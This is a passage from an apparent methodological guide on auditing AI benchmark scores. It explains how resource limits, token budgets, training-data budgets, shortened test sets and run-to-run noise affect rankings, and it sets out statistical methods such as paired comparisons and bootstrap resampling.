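Up to about three times the specification, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Scores changed little because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, success rose faster than errors fell, so the drop in crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agent could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

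One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents start by installing standard data-science tools, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under both tight and generous limits. A tight limit therefore favours economical agents, while agents that use large resources well benefit more from a generous one. An auditor should treat the two limits as different tests unless the claim specifies the resources.

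The effect had the same direction in other Claude models, but its size varied. It was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators used matching configurations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that single runs on SWE-bench Verified can also differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points by chance, with no change of setting.

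Infrastructure can also prevent a task from running at all. For example, Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated two of its models. A score could differ by up to 4.6 points depending on whether the evaluator counts the 23 missing problems as failures or successes.

### Setting limits that do not affect the score

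Anthropic recommends that a benchmark specify both the resources that the system guarantees for each task and a higher limit at which it shuts the container down. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes, but scores at the two amounts should be within chance variation of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specification met this condition.

An evaluator must apply this rule carefully, because almost any difference in a small experiment will fall within chance variation. In Anthropic's data, the success rate varied by nearly 2 points in the range where the company found no clear change. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then run enough attempts to detect it.

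According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, describes the same problem in a later version, where agents failed some tasks because the budget was too small for the work.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the tasks with much more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds the output length limit.

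A limit that has no effect on one model may still lower another's score. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit even in the new version. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and they think it might have helped. Any claim about Sonnet 5's rank would require running it again with that setting. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 in the same update, so the change in a model's score between versions does not measure the effect of the new limits alone.

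### Why a score at one token budget may be a lower bound

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a certain number of tokens. If the agent was still making progress, its failure shows only that it needed more tokens than it had. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For pass-or-fail tasks, they define the score at a budget of *t* tokens as

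*S*(*t*) = (number of attempts that reach a correct answer within *t* tokens) / (total number of attempts).

This score can't fall as *t* increases, because an attempt that succeeds within 1 million tokens has also succeeded within 10 million. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts, each limited to 50 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.2, 0.7, 1.8, 4, 9 and 30 million tokens. The agent gives up early on three others and is still working on one when it reaches the limit.

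| Token budget | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% |
| 5 million | 40% |
| 10 million | 50% |
| 50 million | 60% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would report 20%, which is a lower bound on the score at any larger budget. At 50 million tokens, only one attempt is unfinished, so more tokens could raise the score to 70% at most. An evaluator can produce the whole table from one set of long runs by recording when each attempt first succeeds.

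The argument depends on giving credit for any correct answer along the way. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The score is also a lower bound only for larger budgets with the same harness, and cheating or familiarity with the questions from training could still make it overstate ability. For a customer who plans to use 1 million tokens per task, the score at 1 million is the relevant one.

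### How much larger budgets help

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger budgets than usual on most of their benchmarks. They also let the models submit many answers and credited them if any was correct. In half of the runs, the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of run. For HealthBench, which awards partial marks, the last column counts the responses that reached a set score.

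| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
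| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

The gain on Terminal-Bench was small partly because the usual budget was already close to the limit tested. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, even though that budget was small.

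On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the harness marked each answer right or wrong. A programmer who runs tests gets similar feedback, but someone asking a factual question usually doesn't. An auditor should therefore leave the feedback out unless the intended users can check answers in a similar way.

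The evaluator can also use a token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that together had the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did better there with one long attempt; short attempts help little if none of them has enough tokens to finish.

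### Effects on comparisons and trends

A tight token budget affects long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed budget can therefore make an agent's time horizon look too short. AISI's finding comes from cyber and software tasks and may not hold elsewhere.

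On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the estimated trend in progress for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Comparing an old model at a small budget with a new one at a large budget would exaggerate the improvement, but testing both at a small budget could hide some of it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range.

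AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This matters for safety assessments, which often test whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because a well-funded attacker would not stop at the evaluator's token limit.

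The same work proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, ten attempts at a small budget cost $10 in total and produce one success, ten at a medium budget cost $30 and produce five, and ten at a large budget cost $100 and produce six. The cost per success is therefore $10 at the small budget, $6 at the medium and about $17 at the large. A buyer can use this measure to find the most economical budget, here the medium one. An evaluator who chose the same budget would underestimate the limit of the model's ability, because the score is still rising beyond it.

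### Checking whether the budget is the problem

Larger token budgets do not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget brought one model only a negligible improvement on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, although the model's high token use had suggested that it needed more.

An easy first check is to count the failed runs that used up their budget. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use a robot to take measurements at a laboratory bench, reports that only 8.6% of failed runs had done so, while the rest had submitted an answer or stopped early. If an agent fails 40% of its runs and 8.6% of those failures used up the budget, a larger budget could raise its success rate by at most 3.4 percentage points, provided the extra budget doesn't change how the agent works.

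An agent that stops early may have misunderstood the task. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens each, and 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent saw a shortened view of its input file, ignored the warning and concluded that the file held 49 items, when it held millions. It submitted 49 answers after using almost none of its tokens. However, some runs that had reached the limit improved substantially when the researchers let them continue.

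A token limit can also cause almost every failure. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested an agent on building simulated circuits. With 115,000 output tokens, the agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs because it typically used up its budget before writing anything. With 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62. An auditor who had tested only budgets below 115,000 would have seen success rates stay near zero and might have concluded that extra tokens made no difference.

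The researchers also checked whether the agent was responding to the budget stated in its instructions. They left the stated budget at 115,000 tokens but allowed 230,000, and the agent succeeded in all four runs, so the actual limit made the difference in this test. But when the harness kept the agent informed about its remaining budget, the agent used the information to stop in time. An auditor needs separate runs for each budget if the agent can see it, because the agent may plan differently under a small budget, and cutting off a 10-million-token run would not show its score at 1 million.

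## Varying the amount of data

A benchmark can have two data budgets. The training budget is the number of examples a system may learn from, and the test budget is the number of items that count towards its score. Raising the training budget changes the system, usually for the better, while raising the test budget gives a more precise measurement of the same system. An auditor has to retrain the system for each new training budget, but can try a smaller test budget by rescoring a subset of the stored answers.

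### Learning curves and why they cross

A learning curve plots a system's error on new data against the number of examples it learned from. According to Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, studies often find that a power law with an offset fits these curves well, although no single formula fits them all:

error = *a* / *n*^*b* + *c*.

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that depend on the method and the task. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches *c*. A flexible method may have a low *c* but a high *a*, because it can represent complicated patterns but needs many examples to find the right one. A simpler method may do better with few examples but stop improving sooner.

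Suppose method A has an error of 0.05 + 2/√*n* and method B has an error of 0.10 + 1/√*n*. Their errors are equal when 1/√*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = 400.

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 20% |
| 400 | 15% | 15% |
| 2,500 | 9% | 12% |
| 6,400 | 7.5% | 11.25% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

B has lower error than A at 100 examples but higher error at 2,500. Averaging over sizes does not settle which is better, because the result depends on which sizes are included. B has the lower average error over the first three rows (15.7% versus 16.3%), but A has the lower average when the fourth row is included (14.1% versus 14.6%). Viering and Loog warn that such averages treat every size as equally likely and hide where the learning curves cross.

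The curves of older methods often cross. In one comparison that Viering and Loog describe, the curves of logistic regression, a simple method, and decision trees, a more flexible one, crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression was ahead on small samples and decision trees on large ones. In another comparison, the curves of logistic regression and the even simpler naive Bayes crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. The true share could be higher, because some curves may cross only beyond the largest sample available. Some researchers have suggested that the curves of deep neural networks do not cross, but Viering and Loog think there may be exceptions.

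### When more data gives worse results

A method's performance can also get worse as the amount of training data grows. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained more than 20 standard methods on 72 datasets, repeating each measurement 25 times. About 14% of the learning curves either got significantly worse at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns, though up to 5% could be false alarms. These problems were concentrated in a few methods. They affected none of the curves for gradient boosting but nearly half of those for linear discriminant analysis, whose error tends to peak when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of features.

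Some of the peaks came from how the software divided the training data into small batches. At certain training-set sizes, the last batch held only one or a few examples, which disrupted the neural network's training. An auditor who finds a sudden drop at one size should try a few sizes close to it. Yan and colleagues tested eight sizes for every doubling of the data, four times as many as an earlier database that showed fewer irregular curves.

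### One sound detector at four training budgets

Alpay and Alakkad trained Dilated, one of the six sound detectors in their tolerance sweep, on 15%, 35%, 65% and 100% of their 960 clean recordings, and tested each version on the same 420 recordings. The detector sometimes scored higher with less data than with the full set.

They conclude that clean training data alone does not determine how well a detector copes with echo and combined distortions. This is plausible because the training recordings were all clean, while most of the test recordings were degraded. Extra clean examples could have taught the detector details that distortion removes.

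The evidence is thin, though. Alpay and Alakkad describe what happened "in the observed run" and report no repeated seeds for any of the four sizes. They leave the curve and its numbers in the files that accompany the paper. A reader of the paper alone cannot tell which sizes beat the full set, by how much, or whether a new seed could produce a difference that large.

Other results in the paper suggest that the curve may be nearly flat. In a separate check with three seeds, a dilated detector trained on 360 clean recordings averaged 0.516, with a standard deviation of 0.008. In the main results, the dilated detector trained on all 960 recordings scored 0.522. The comparison is rough because the test recordings differed, but if the curve is that flat, a detector trained on less data could easily outscore one trained on more by chance.

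An experiment on a single detector also cannot show whether a ranking depends on the training budget. The three-seed check is more useful here. With 360 recordings, adding degraded copies to the training data raised the score from 0.516 to 0.721. In a similar experiment with 960 recordings, it raised the score from 0.510 to 0.777. Adding degraded copies therefore helped at both budgets.

### How reporting by budget developed

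Semi-supervised learning methods learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, so researchers in the field had an early reason to care about data budgets. They usually tested a method by hiding most of the labels in an existing dataset. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the standard was to keep 4,000 labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena et al., 2018) argued that evaluators should vary the amounts of both labelled and unlabelled data, and found that methods differed substantially in how sensitive they were to each.

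Oliver and colleagues also pointed out that researchers were leaving some labelled data out of the budget. Many papers on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, trained on only 1,000 labelled images but used about 7,000 more to tune the method. Anyone who had those 7,000 labels would train on them. With a realistically small tuning set, it is much harder to tell which version of a method is best. If a version is right 90% of the time, its accuracy measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points on 7,000.

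The amount of tuning also matters. Oliver and colleagues gave every method 1,000 tuning trials, including a baseline that used only the labelled data. An earlier paper had reported that one semi-supervised method cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%. Oliver and colleagues found that it cut the error only from 20.26% to 16.37%. They also used a different network, so the extra tuning of the baseline may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

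Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a method's expected performance as a function of its search budget, the number of tuning trials. In an invented example, method C scores 80% on every trial, while method D scores 90% on one trial in five and 70% on the others. After *k* independent trials, D's best score will be 90% unless all *k* scored 70%, so its expected best score is 90 − 20 × 0.8^*k*. That is 74% after one trial, 79.8% after three and 81.8% after four. C is therefore the better choice for budgets of up to three trials, and D is better for larger ones. A paper that reported only the best of 20 trials would not show that the choice depends on the budget.

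### Whether rankings change in recent studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare methods at more than one data budget, and the methods' rankings change only in some cases. Many of these studies concern active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) compared four ways of choosing images, with these results (mean average precision, out of 100).

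| Method | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Entropy (images the model is least sure about) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| DSUE | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| FDSU | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Entropy beats random choice at 10 images and loses to it at every larger budget. Its early lead is within the reported spread, so the safer conclusion is that a test at 10 images could not have shown how badly it would do later. FDSU leads DSUE at all five budgets, but by at most 0.6 points, and the two methods' reported ranges overlap every time. These five leads are also weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because images chosen early in active learning normally stay in the training set.

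*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) shows a clearer crossing in simulations of ways to rank 100 items from people's choices between pairs. The Swiss InfoGain method did best over most of the range from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, but Borda-Copeland clearly overtook it above about 15,000. Since 100 items form 4,950 pairs, that is about three judgments per pair on average. Few projects would collect that much data, so most users could ignore the crossing.

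In other studies, the methods converge or keep their order. On one dataset in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), two methods often improved faster early on, but most of the methods that chose examples deliberately ended up with similar accuracy, while random choice stayed behind. Testing only the largest budget would miss most of the differences between the deliberate methods. In *SEED* (2026), a study of malware detection, the proposed method beat its rival CADE on every benchmark at labelling budgets of 50, 150, 200 and 250. This supports the claim that it outperforms CADE within that fairly narrow range.

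### Choosing the training subsets

Yan and colleagues built their curves from nested subsets, in which each larger training set contains all the smaller ones. This method resembles a real project that keeps collecting data, and it ensures that any change from one size to the next comes only from adding examples. However, an unusual first subset affects every later point, so a single nested curve can be smooth but misleading. With independent subsets, the auditor draws each training set afresh, so an unusual draw affects only one point, but the curve is bumpier.

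Repeating a nested sequence of subsets from several random starting points gives most of the benefits of both nested and independently drawn subsets. All the systems should train on the same subsets, so that none gets an easier sample. In active learning, where the methods pick their own examples, they can at least begin with the same model and initial data. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) started six selection methods from an identical model trained on the same 5% of the images, so later differences could not come from the initial training.

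Random subsets of the same dataset also overlap more as they grow. Two random subsets that each contain 65% of 960 recordings share about 406 of their 624 recordings on average, and at 100% the subsets are identical. Partly because of this overlap, the spread between runs shrinks as the subsets grow, so it understates how much the result could change with a newly collected dataset.

### Keeping or changing the rest of the training recipe

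Changing the number of examples can also change the amount of training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) sets seven budgets, from 100 to 10,000 labelled images, and always trains for 10 passes through the data. The smallest run therefore processes 1,000 images, counting repeats, and the largest processes 100,000. Any gain at the larger budgets could come from more varied images, more training or both.

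*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by fixing training at 15,000 model updates, so that smaller training sets repeat more often. It compares BERT, a well-known language model, with PIXEL, which reads text as an image. With more examples, PIXEL gained 12.0 points on a sentiment test and 6.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while BERT gained only modestly. A comparison at a small data budget would therefore favour BERT more than one at a large budget. Even the runs with the fewest examples reached more than 99.5% accuracy on their training data, so too little training is unlikely to explain their lower scores.

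The auditor also has to decide whether to retune each method at every dataset size. The best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, and Viering and Loog recommend retuning for each training set. A method tuned on 10,000 examples may do badly on 100 only because its settings don't suit the smaller set. Retuning shows what each method can achieve at a given data budget, provided the tuning examples count towards that budget. Keeping the settings fixed is the right test for a product that people will use without retuning, because it shows how performance changes with more data under the same settings.

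Retuning takes a lot of computation, and even careful studies skip it. Oliver and colleagues tuned their methods thoroughly on the standard benchmarks, then used the same settings for all their experiments. Yan and colleagues used the software's default settings, and their experiments still took 600,000 hours of processor time. They leave open whether the irregular curves would remain after tuning. An auditor without enough compute to retune at every size could retune at the smallest and largest sizes, and on both sides of any crossing.

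### When training and testing share the same labels

Examples used for testing can't be used for training, which matters when labels are scarce. One solution is to draw a training set of the desired size, test on all the remaining examples, and repeat with new draws. This uses every labelled example, but the test set shrinks as the training set grows. With 1,000 labelled examples, a system trained on 100 is tested on 900, while one trained on 900 is tested on only 100. The results are therefore least precise for the largest training sets, where readers usually look for the final ranking. Holding back a fixed test set avoids this problem but leaves less data for training.

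*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) simulated training budgets of 5 to 100 labeled examples and found that repeating the split was worthwhile at every size. Some of its statistics broke down at the smallest budgets, where each test portion held only one or two examples.

### Shortened test sets

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers have looked for small sets of items that give nearly the same result. A common approach is to keep the items that discriminate best between strong and weak models. An item discriminates well if the six best of 12 models answer it correctly and the other six do not, while an item that all 12 get right doesn't help rank them. Parupudi cites earlier work in which about 100 well-chosen items reproduced the scores and ranks of a full benchmark, but points out that those researchers checked this under a single fixed harness.

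Parupudi tested the effect of varying the harness, using the results for 12 models under 26 settings. A possible winner is again any model that comes first in at least one setting.

| Test set | Possible winners |
|---|---|
| All 3,679 items | 4 |
| 100 random items | 5.1 on average |
| 100 most discriminating items | 5.7 on average |

The increase from 4 to 5.1 is unsurprising for a smaller test. With 100 items, each is worth a full percentage point, so a model can come first in some setting because the sampled items happened to suit it. But the number of items is not the only influence. When Parupudi removed one of the four source benchmarks, leaving 3,000 items, the number of possible winners fell from 4 to 3.

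The further increase from 5.1 to 5.7 is weak evidence that choosing discriminating items makes a ranking less stable. With only 12 models, many items have the same discrimination score. Only 36 items scored above the cut-off for the top 100, and 102 tied for the remaining 64 places. Parupudi filled those places at random 200 times. One version had four possible winners, 85 had five, 94 had six and 20 had seven, so 43% of the versions had no more possible winners than a typical random set.

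Parupudi repeated the whole procedure with eight seeds, and the discriminating items produced more possible winners every time, by 0.6 to 0.9 on average. Tie-breaking therefore doesn't explain the difference. But every version included the same 36 items and drew the rest from the same 102, and Parupudi used the same 12 models to choose the items and to count the winners. Repeating the draw cannot show whether other models or questions would give the same result. Parupudi calls the effect modest and does not rely on it.

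Parupudi puts more weight on a direct link between discrimination and sensitivity to the harness. On the 100 most discriminating items, an average of 96% of the models switched between right and wrong answers across the 26 settings, compared with 85% on all items. The correlation over the full benchmark was 0.28, so discrimination accounts for only about 8% of the variation in sensitivity. Some link is also expected, because an item that every model gets wrong in every setting can't separate the models, and its results don't change with the harness.

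Anyone who shortens a benchmark can choose the items using one group of models and check the shortened version on another. The check should compare the short and full rankings under several settings, because the two could agree under the reference setting but put different models first when the prompt changes. This requires no new model runs if the full results for each item are available, as they are for Parupudi's study.

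## Telling sensitivity from chance

A score that changes when the prompt changes might have changed just as much on a second run with the old prompt. An audit therefore needs repeated runs at a single setting to show how much the score varies by chance.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three language models with two agent programs (software that lets a model search files and run commands) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

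The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A two-point improvement based on one run of each agent could easily be noise.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not solve the problem. The model should then always pick the most probable token, but small rounding differences on the hardware can change which token that is. The standard deviations at temperature 0 ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and were above 1.5 in three of the six combinations. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

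Small differences matter because an agent builds on its own earlier output. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Short tasks leave less room for this. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that each required correctly written requests to software tools. Over ten runs at temperature 0, only one task changed between right and wrong for one model, three for another and four for the third.

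Chen and colleagues also report that rewording the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it. But they measured variation from rewording on individual tasks and variation from rerunning on whole scores, which vary less because changes on different tasks partly cancel out. Their appendix also gives the rerun variation for individual tasks. By that measure, rewording caused about four times as much variation as rerunning for Llama 3.1 8B, less than twice as much for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no more for Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor has to measure both kinds of variation at the same level, either on individual tasks or on whole scores.

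### Repeating every setting

Repeating only the reference setting is not enough, because some settings are noisier than others. In Yorke's experiment with judge instructions, rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, but rerunning one version that asked for a bare verdict changed it on only 2.0%.

Yorke therefore compares the effect of each change of instructions with the average rerun noise of the two versions. Telling the judge that the task was coding assistance changed 23.3% of outcomes. Reruns changed 21.2% under the default and 17.7% under the new version, an average of about 19.5%. The excess is 3.8 points (95% interval 1.8 to 6.0). Using only the default's reruns would have given an excess of 2.1 points, with an interval that includes zero.

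Subtracting the noise can mislead when there is a lot of it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judge models to assess items twice with the same instructions and again with reworded ones. When rating the coherence of summaries, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 63.0% of the time with the same instructions and 62.8% with reworded ones. This small difference doesn't show that the judge is insensitive to wording, because its ratings changed so often under identical instructions that there was little agreement left for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues interpret a comparison only if the judge gives the same answer at least 90% of the time when the instructions are unchanged.

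### Why the span grows with the number of settings

Each extra setting can widen the span by chance, but can never narrow it. Suppose the settings have no effect and each score varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

| Settings tested, one run each | Expected span from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
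| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 25 | 5.9 points |

These are average spans, and chance often produces larger ones. With five settings, chance produces a span above 5.8 points about one time in 20. An auditor who tests 25 settings once each and reports a six-point span has found no sign of sensitivity. The spans of two audits are also not comparable if one audit tested more settings.

Chance also produces rank reversals. If system A is truly one point better than system B and both have this much noise, B will score higher in about 32% of single-run comparisons. Over ten settings, chance alone would produce about three reversals.

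Averaging four runs at each setting halves the standard deviation and therefore every span in the table. The table assumes a normal distribution, which seems reasonable because 11 of the 12 combinations in the SWE-bench experiment passed a test for it, although ten runs can reveal only large departures. The table does not apply when the auditor rescores the same stored answers, for example at a new tolerance, because the scores then share run-to-run noise.

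### What repeated runs cannot remove

A benchmark score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula that separates this from run-to-run noise. If a model answers *n* items *k* times each, the variance of its mean score (the square of the standard deviation) is

(*μ* − *μ*² − *σ*²) / (*nk*) + *σ*² / *n*.

The model has some chance *p* of answering each item correctly. The average of these chances across all possible items is *μ*, and their variance is *σ*², which is large when the model finds some items easy and others nearly impossible. A right-or-wrong answer to one item has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which averages *μ* − *μ*² − *σ*² over all items. More runs reduce the noise from answering, which comes from this average variance, but only more items reduce the noise from choosing the items, which comes from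 *σ*².

For 200 items with *μ* = 0.7 and *σ*² = 0.1, the numerator of the first fraction is 0.7 − 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.11.

| Runs per item | Noise from answering | Noise from choosing items | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00055 | 0.0005 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 0.00011 | 0.0005 | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0005 | 2.2 points |

*Invented values, for illustration only.*

Five runs remove most of the noise from answering but reduce the standard deviation by less than a quarter. Running 400 items once each would reduce it to 2.3 points with fewer than half as many answers.

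The second term matters if the claim is about the ability that the items are meant to sample, as most benchmark claims are, but not if it is only about how the model does on these 200 items. The differences between Bjarnason's runs show only the first kind of noise, because every run used the same 500 tasks.

The formula can also help an auditor spot faulty runs. Zhang, Cai and Chen ran Llama 3.1 8B 50 times on the GSM8K word problems. Based on their figures, the best and worst runs should differ by about 3 points, but the gap was 18.6. Independent random errors could not plausibly produce a gap that large, so something probably went wrong in at least one run.

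### Comparing systems on the same items

When two systems answer the same items, the auditor can make a paired comparison by subtracting one system's result from the other's on each item and analysing the differences. If both systems tend to do badly on the same items, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in noise because it needs no extra runs.

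Suppose two systems both have the values in the last example. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. The second row applies if each item is equally hard for both systems.

| Items | One run per item | Five runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| A different 200 for each system | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| The same 200 for both | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |

*Invented values, for illustration only.*

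Repeating runs helps much more when the comparison is paired, because the noise from choosing items no longer limits the precision. The benefit is usually smaller with real systems, because items that are hard for one are not always hard for another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or repeated runs, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either method alone lowers that to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

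Sharing random seeds can also help if the seed controls something that affects both systems, such as the order of the answer options or the choice of training examples. A shared seed for generating text does little for two different language models, because the same random number produces different words in each. The harness also has to match results by item, because misaligned results would ruin the pairing.

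### Keeping related items together

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. When Miller accounted for this grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the mean score) roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

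The auditor can allow for groups by resampling, a method also known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw passages at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the questions, runs and settings that belong to each drawn passage together.
3. Recalculate the quantity of interest, such as A's lead over B.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

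Yorke did this with 20,000 draws of whole prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides paired and grouped methods for evaluation data.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models' answers to MMLU questions in 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, they could clearly tell the models apart. When they treated each subject as a single unit, the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The ranks were clear again when they treated each prompt as a unit. The ranking would therefore probably hold with new wordings of the prompt, but parts of it might change with new subjects.

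Systems can form groups too. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. If Bellibatlu and colleagues had treated the judges as independent, they could have concluded that rewording reduced agreement by more than 2 points on all four tasks. After they grouped the judges by developer, they could conclude this for only two tasks.

### Testing whether the lead changes

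For a claim that system A beats system B, the auditor needs to test whether A's lead changes with the setting, not whether each score does. Statisticians call such a change an interaction between system and setting.

Suppose both systems answer 400 items under two prompts. Under the second prompt, each system gets 48 items wrong that it got right under the first, and gets 16 right that it had gotten wrong.

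| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 78% | 70% | −8 points (−11.8 to −4.2) |
| System B | 74% | 66% | −8 points (−11.8 to −4.2) |
| A's lead | 4 points | 4 points | 0 points (−3.9 to 3.9) |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

To get the last row, the auditor calculates for each item

(A's result − B's result under prompt 1) − (A's result − B's result under prompt 2).

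Suppose this value is +1 on 32 items, −1 on another 32 and 0 on the remaining 336. The mean is 0, the variance is 64/400 = 0.16, and the standard error is √(0.16/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way.

The second prompt clearly makes the test harder, but there is no sign that it favours either system. This doesn't prove that the lead is stable, because the interval allows a change of almost 4 points, enough to wipe out nearly all of A's lead. To show stability, the auditor should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say 2 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that margin.

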